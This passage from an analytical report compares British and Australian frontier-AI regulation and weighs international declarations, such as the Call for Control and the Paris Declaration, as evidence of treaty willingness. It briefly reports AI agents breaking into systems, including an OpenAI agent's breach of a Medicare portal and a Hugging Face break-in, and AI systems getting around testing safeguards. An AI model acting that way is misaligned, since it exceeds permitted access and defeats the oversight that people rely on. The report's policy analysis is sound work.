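- The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a company publishes a model's weights.
- People whom AI harms have inadequate means of redress.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

California's law already deals with incident reports and whistleblowers. The gap on internal use can allow incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

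The committee recommended that the government combine five approaches because each has limits by itself. They are targeted legislation, a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

By then the government had started on a narrower measure. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related threats, including systems that evade human oversight. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control.

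A week later the government tabled an amendment. Smith, who opposes it, explains that the bill could cover an AI developer anywhere in the world as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. But the details depend on secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

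On Smith's reading, this could become the strongest power over frontier developers that any British government has sought. But it would not in itself be a frontier-specific rule, because it would depend on who uses a model rather than what the model can do, and because developers would have no definite duties until ministers wrote the regulations. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

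### Principles before a bill

Burnham set out his own approach on 30 November in evidence to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute's directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

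Burnham proposed four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

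The money is better evidence of commitment than the principles, although much of it will pay for ordinary cyber defence. Three of the four principles correspond to gaps the business committee listed, but Burnham did not offer to fill those gaps by law. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree the compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, but the government has no timetable for a bill.

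There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, and British testers had already lost access to new models that September when the White House objected. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. He is right that a British law could not stop a laboratory in California from training a dangerous model. If the G20 agreed on common rules, developers would also have less reason to withhold their models from any one country.

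This strategy depends on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on preventing loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so they will be present. If either refuses, Britain will have waited a year for an agreement that does not cover most of the companies it is worried about. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommended closer cooperation among middle powers. That would be easier to arrange but would leave out the governments with the most control over frontier developers.

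Some of the gaps fall within Britain's own jurisdiction, so it could act on them without waiting. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament could protect whistleblowers there without another government's agreement. It could also require companies that sell models in Britain to report serious incidents, as the EU already does. Burnham himself accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit.

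Agreeing the compact before legislating therefore looks strategic for powers that could provoke a conflict with Washington, such as the power to halt a release, but looks like delay for the rest. A government that meant to legislate after the summit would probably draft and consult on a bill during 2027. If it starts only once the compact is agreed, it will have less than two years before the next general election, due by August 2029. Reynolds's rejection of compulsory testing, less than a week after Burnham called for independent checks, suggests that ministers have not agreed on what a bill would contain.

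### Australia's guardrails

In January 2024 the Australian government said it was considering mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings, and that its approach would be consistent with the Bletchley Declaration. Defenders of soft law expect governments to use declarations this way in domestic policy. But the consultation behind the announcement had begun in June 2023, five months before the summit.

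The industry minister, Ed Husic, published the full proposal in September 2024. Its ten guardrails included managing risks, testing models before and after deployment, keeping people in control, and undergoing assessments to show compliance. They would have applied to high-risk uses and to general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody could foresee everything such models might do. The plan covered more than frontier models, but it would have bound every frontier developer operating in Australia. The government also issued a voluntary standard with nearly the same guardrails, which companies could follow in the meantime.

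Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority, but Husic lost his post. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had found where existing law fell short. The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan that December and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators. It had announced its safety institute the week before.

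Australia's retreat helps test the explanations of Britain's, but the comparison cannot separate domestic causes from American influence, because both countries had centre-left governments worried about low productivity and both retreated in the year Trump returned to office. Australia endorsed the Paris text and Britain refused it, yet both gave up or postponed their binding rules. Someone predicting domestic policy from who endorsed the text would have expected Australia to continue.

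In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules.

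The delay in telling the Australian government is a stronger argument for regulation than the damage is. California's incident-reporting law was already in force, but it requires developers to inform Californian officials, not foreign governments whose systems an agent has entered. Only Australia could legally require developers to inform its own government.

A parliamentary committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations that November, including one for a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government does not have to accept them.

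| | In place by early December 2026 | Proposed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators; a safety institute without statutory powers; an offence of creating sexual deepfakes | A law on the most powerful models (2024); powers over AI suppliers in the cyber bill (October 2026); the Manchester Compact (for November 2027) |
| Australia | Existing regulators; voluntary guidance; a safety institute; an offence of sharing sexual deepfakes | Tougher rules after the Medicare breach; a safety regulator recommended by a parliamentary committee (both November 2026) |

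### Incidents, elections and endorsements

The two governments changed direction six times between them, which allows a rough comparison of what preceded each change.

| Change | Recent election or new leader | Recent AI incident | Latest summit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain promises binding rules, July 2024 | General election that month | None of note | Seoul, endorsed |
| Australia proposes guardrails, September 2024 | None | None of note | Seoul, endorsed |
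| Britain postpones its bill, February 2025 | None at home; new American president | None of note | Paris, refused |
| Australia drops its guardrails, December 2025 | Election in May; new industry minister | None of note | Paris, endorsed |
| Britain seeks powers through the cyber bill, October 2026 | New prime minister | Hugging Face break-in | New Delhi, endorsed |
| Australia plans tougher rules, November 2026 | None | Medicare breach | New Delhi, endorsed |

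All four moves towards regulation followed an endorsement, but so did one of the two retreats. The other retreat followed Britain's only refusal to endorse, and the apparent link between endorsement and regulation depends on that single refusal. The link is also misleading for 2026, because the New Delhi text made no claim about catastrophic risk. Both governments also supported the international texts of autumn 2026, so their endorsements remained similar regardless of what they did at home.

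Elections and changes of leader predicted when policy might change better than they predicted its direction. Britain's 2024 election brought a promise of regulation, while Australia's 2025 election returned the same party, which later retreated from regulation. The responsible minister may have mattered more than the party, since Australia's proposed guardrails lost their main sponsor when Husic left the post.

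Both moves in 2026 followed incidents, but neither retreat did. In March of that year, Chatham House (2026) had argued that lasting systems of governance come more often from crises than from foresight. Its examples include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks. Such lists leave out crises that changed nothing, so they exaggerate how reliably a disaster leads to regulation. Incidents also don't explain why both governments proposed binding rules in 2024, before any AI system had caused a comparable incident.

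The Medicare breach was far smaller than Chernobyl, but it still prompted a response from the Australian government, which had abandoned its rules less than a year earlier. The government may have responded because the agent entered its own systems. By early December, the breach had led only to a plan, as had Australia's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration.

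## What declarations reveal about willingness to join a treaty

Treaty willingness means a state's readiness to accept binding international obligations on frontier AI, including verification, or outside checks on whether it complies. A state could regulate its own developers strictly and still be unwilling to join a treaty, because a treaty would take away some of the freedom it has over domestic rules. A government can repeal its own frontier-specific rule, as the United States did, and no foreign official has a right to check how it enforces one.

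### Agreeing on a danger but not on inspectors

By the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all said they wanted to end nuclear testing. Their instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away but could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year. The Soviets, who suspected the inspections were a cover for spying, were offering three. The treaty the three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

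Governments could get stuck at the same point over AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 30 by secretly training a model above an agreed limit, and would lose 100 if other states caught and punished it. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below 30%. If satellites and informants would expose only 10% of breaches, each side will expect the other to cheat. Inspectors might raise that to 50%, but they would also see how a data centre uses its chips, and perhaps some military or commercial secrets. A government that values the treaty's reduction in risk at 15 and keeping those secrets at 20 will refuse to join, however sincerely it believes in the danger. Inspections also deter cheating only if other states punish the cheats they catch.

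In September 2025, a group of campaigners and experts called for international "red lines" on AI. They left governments to choose the limits but wanted any agreement to include "a clear list of prohibitions", auditable verification and an independent oversight body, according to Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*. The Bletchley Declaration contains no list of prohibitions, auditable verification or independent oversight body.

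### Two declarations that led to treaties

In February 2007, 49 governments met in Oslo to discuss cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded for civilians to find. Forty-six endorsed the Oslo Declaration, in which they promised to conclude by 2008 a legally binding ban on cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and 94 signed it when it opened for signature that December. Roughly 85% of the Oslo endorsers signed that month, compared with a little over a third of all other states.

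Some of that gap reflects who attended, since governments that already disliked the weapons were the most likely to go to Oslo. But endorsement was also informative, because governments could attend without endorsing the declaration, as Japan, Poland and Romania did. Japan later signed the treaty anyway, and Finland endorsed the declaration but then decided not to sign. The United States, Russia and China, which all had large stocks, stayed out of the process.

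The cluster munitions treaty requires less of its members than a frontier AI treaty probably would. Members report on their own stockpiles every year, and the treaty has no permanent inspectors.

The campaign for a nuclear ban went through more stages, so it shows more clearly where states drop out. At a Vienna conference in December 2014, Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. Other states endorsed the pledge, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, and most of them voted in 2017 for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

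| What states did | Number of states | Nuclear-armed states among them |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a 2015 statement that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again | 159 | 0 |
| Endorsed the Humanitarian Pledge | 127 | 0 |
| Voted to adopt the treaty, July 2017 | 122 | 0 |
| Had become parties to the treaty by late 2025 | 74 | 0 |

Japan joined the 2015 statement but neither the pledge nor the treaty, because it relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France also acknowledged the danger in January 2022, when they jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but they still would not accept a ban.

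The pledge was a good guide to which states would support a treaty, but those states had no nuclear weapons to give up. Similarly, a long list of endorsers of an AI declaration would be misleading if it left out the countries where the frontier developers work.

### A treaty that many signed and few hurried to ratify

One binding treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and the EU. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in the first half of 2025. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to enter into force, but a year after it opened, none of the signatories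 had ratified it.

A state that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify it, but takes on few other obligations. The Biden administration signed two months before the election that returned Trump to office, so the US signature is poor evidence of what the current government would accept.

Even ratifying the convention would reveal little about how seriously a government takes catastrophic risk. The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each state decide how to deal with private companies, and it excludes national defence. It sets no limits on frontier models and gives international inspectors no right to examine them. A government could ratify it out of concern about biased algorithms in welfare offices while believing that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated.

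### Positions at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created, without a vote, a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it, and neither body deals with military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

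Voting for a panel that cannot restrict anyone commits a government to little, so the 117 votes are weak evidence of willingness to join a treaty. The American vote against the panel is more informative, because a government that objects to the UN appointing scientists to write reports is unlikely to admit UN inspectors to its data centres. It might still accept a smaller arrangement with China or with its own allies.

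In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. On 21 September, after the Hugging Face break-in, it warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. The next day Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

China, by contrast, "is not opposed to international oversight" within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China currently risks little by taking this position, because nobody is likely to ask it to open its laboratories to UN inspectors while the United States refuses to take part. China may be sincere, but its position would be evidence of willingness to join a treaty only if the United States dropped its refusal.

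### The Call for Control

On the day of the panel's warning, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, released a declaration joined by other leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) said that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security", and that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. It called for companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

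Only the leaders' last request bears on a treaty. They asked UN members only to "explore" founding a global body that could write standards, "enable verification" and convene governments once a model passes a capability threshold. No Bletchley or Seoul text had proposed such a body. But the leaders named no treaty or deadline, and the thresholds that would trigger a meeting are presumably of the kind that ministers in Seoul hoped to propose and never did.

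Accounts of the Call tended to make it sound stronger. In the accompanying press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb urged states to act so that such institutions would exist and did not mention exploring them. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP news agency report, described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". The nearest wording in the Call is "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but the leaders addressed that to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors, and did not promise to legislate.

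The first published list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Aguirre's figure of 22 countries evidently counts names. Ten of the 20 countries were on the Bletchley list and ten were not:

- On the Bletchley list: Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates
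- Not on it: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway, South Africa

The Dutch government published the Call a day later, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed 21 countries and the Commission as supporters. Either one country had joined overnight or the count includes Finland twice. About half the supporters had no part in Bletchley in either case, because an extra country would only make the split eleven to ten one way or the other.

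Counting New Zealand, 10 of the 29 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration joined the Call (34%), compared with 10 of the other 164 UN members (6%). As with national laws, the many small or poor countries among the 164 skew this comparison. Among the individual countries in the G20, 4 of the 15 Bletchley endorsers joined (27%), as did one of the four others, South Africa (25%). Four countries are too few to rule out a difference, but the G20 figures give no reason to think that endorsing Bletchley predicted joining the Call among large economies.

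The Call distinguishes between governments better than the Bletchley Declaration, which states with different positions signed alike. Most governments had not joined the Call when the first lists came out. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were all absent on 22 September, and nearly every frontier developer is based in one of those six countries.

It was also easy to join. Støre said that when he texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) also reports that Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body, so he had presumably thought about the subject before Støre texted him. Still, no government can accept foreign inspectors that quickly, because it would need advice from its security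 services and probably a vote in its legislature.

*Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call changes. He partly conceded that it may change little, but answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. This is a fair defence of the Call as diplomacy. It also explains why the signatures are such weak evidence of what states would give up, since most of the signatories are not home to the companies that would have to accept outside scrutiny.

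### Paris in November 2026

Seven weeks later, President Macron held a meeting in Paris that produced a more detailed text. Many participants joined by video. The French presidency (Élysée) published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published a version with a full list of signatories as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories expressed concern about misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about "loss of control". None of these concerns appeared in the statement governments endorsed in Paris in February 2025.

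The Dutch government lists nine states as signatories of the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had attended the Bletchley summit, and five were on the first list for the Call for Control. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies but only six states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

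The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. China had endorsed the February 2025 Paris statement, which Britain refused. Britain then signed the new Paris text. A likely reason for the switch is that the new text was about frontier safety. The fall from 58 countries to nine also fits the link that Downs and colleagues saw between the breadth of agreements and their shallowness. But the February event was a full summit and the November one had only about 50 participants, including executives and researchers, so the two lists are not directly comparable.

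Governments made at least two promises in November that outsiders can check. They will offer confidential channels for AI company employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation, and the signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

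Other passages depend on laws that may not exist. The signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have set none for frontier models. They were more cautious about international mechanisms than the leaders behind the Call were. They listed verification as an urgent priority, but mainly meant independent evaluation of companies, not states checking on one another. They also recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" rather than calling for a new institution.

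The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped organise the red lines appeal, objected that the declaration has no penalties, and Stanciuc notes that it has no shared risk limits. Both criticisms are correct, and by the appeal's standards these are the main things a treaty would need. But without the United States and China, the nine governments could not have imposed limits on most frontier developers even if they had agreed on some. A fairer test will be whether they do what they can do alone, for example whether Britain gives AI whistleblowers the protection its MPs found lacking.

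| Text | Treaty promised | Deadline | Position on verification | States with the most to give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo Declaration, 2007 | Yes, a ban on cluster munitions | 2008 | None | Britain, France and Germany in; the US, Russia and China out |
| Humanitarian Pledge, 2014 | Implied, to fill a "legal gap" | None | None | All nine nuclear-armed states out |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | None | Explore an institution that could enable it | US and China out |
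| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | None | Independent evaluation of companies | US and China out |

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, the two governments missing from all four lists, have been talking to each other about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and three accounts of what they had agreed came out afterwards.

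Trump said that the United States and China needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

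These are different commitments. Bessent's version covers only military decisions but would restrict how armed forces use AI. The Chinese version covers all AI and is vague enough to permit almost anything, since hardly any government would admit to having lost control of its systems. Trump's guardrails could mean either or something else.

The safest assumption is that the leaders agreed only on what all the accounts have in common, which is that AI needs some kind of restraint. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders sometimes say things in private that neither side wants in print. But an unwritten promise is hard to verify, because the parties can later disagree about what it was. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the point in their written accounts,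 so outsiders knew what had been agreed even though the agreement had no means of verification.

### A checklist for reading declarations

A declaration is better evidence of treaty willingness the further along the following list it goes, because each step would be more burdensome for a government than the one before. Readers should first check that the commitment is in writing and that the other parties describe it the same way.

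| Step, from weakest to strongest | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States that frontier AI could do very great harm | Joined the Call and the Paris Declaration | Endorsed Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' statement; absent from both 2026 texts |
| 2. Promises action of its own that outsiders can check | Whistleblower channels, published test results | No such promise to other countries |
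| 3. Supports an international body able to verify | Asked UN members to explore one | Rejected any international scheme |
| 4. Promises to negotiate a treaty by a date | No | No |
| 5. Accepts binding limits on its developers | Preparing to apply the EU's AI Act | No general federal rule |
| 6. Agrees to admit international inspectors | No | No |
| 7. Pays for the inspectors and gives them access | No | No |

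Norway reaches the third step and is partly on the fifth, and its recent plans are consistent with this. It will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, it agreed with Britain to look for ways to cooperate on testing. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations and makes everything depend on available resources, which rules out the upper steps.

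Norway has no frontier developer, so the declarations have required little of it so far. Its record on weapons treaties is better evidence of whether it would join one on AI. As foreign minister, Støre launched the process that produced the cluster munitions treaty, which Norway joined along with Britain, France and Germany, although the United States stayed out. Norway also hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, in 2013, but like every other NATO member, it has never joined the nuclear ban. Norway will probably sign an AI treaty if several of its larger allies do, even without the United States, and probably won't if all of NATO is against it.

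A state like Norway could send a stronger signal by acting at home, without waiting for other states. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous lines of development, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Excluding a leading developer would hurt Norwegian businesses that depend on its models, so a government that did not take the risk seriously would be unlikely to do it. Norway's market is too small to change a developer's behaviour by itself, but the EU's might be large enough.

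The United States does worse on the list, and its position matters far more, because a treaty without it would not bind most of the leading developers. But the list leaves out that in June 2026 the American government held back two of Anthropic's models, which no signatory of the Call has done to a company of its own. It was willing to restrict developers but not to let foreigners have a say in how. A UN inspectorate is therefore very unlikely under this president, but a narrow deal with China that each side could check for itself is still possible. Such a deal would most likely appear in the incident channel announced in September. If both governments published the same rules for what they must report through it, and how quickly, the United States would have reached the second step.
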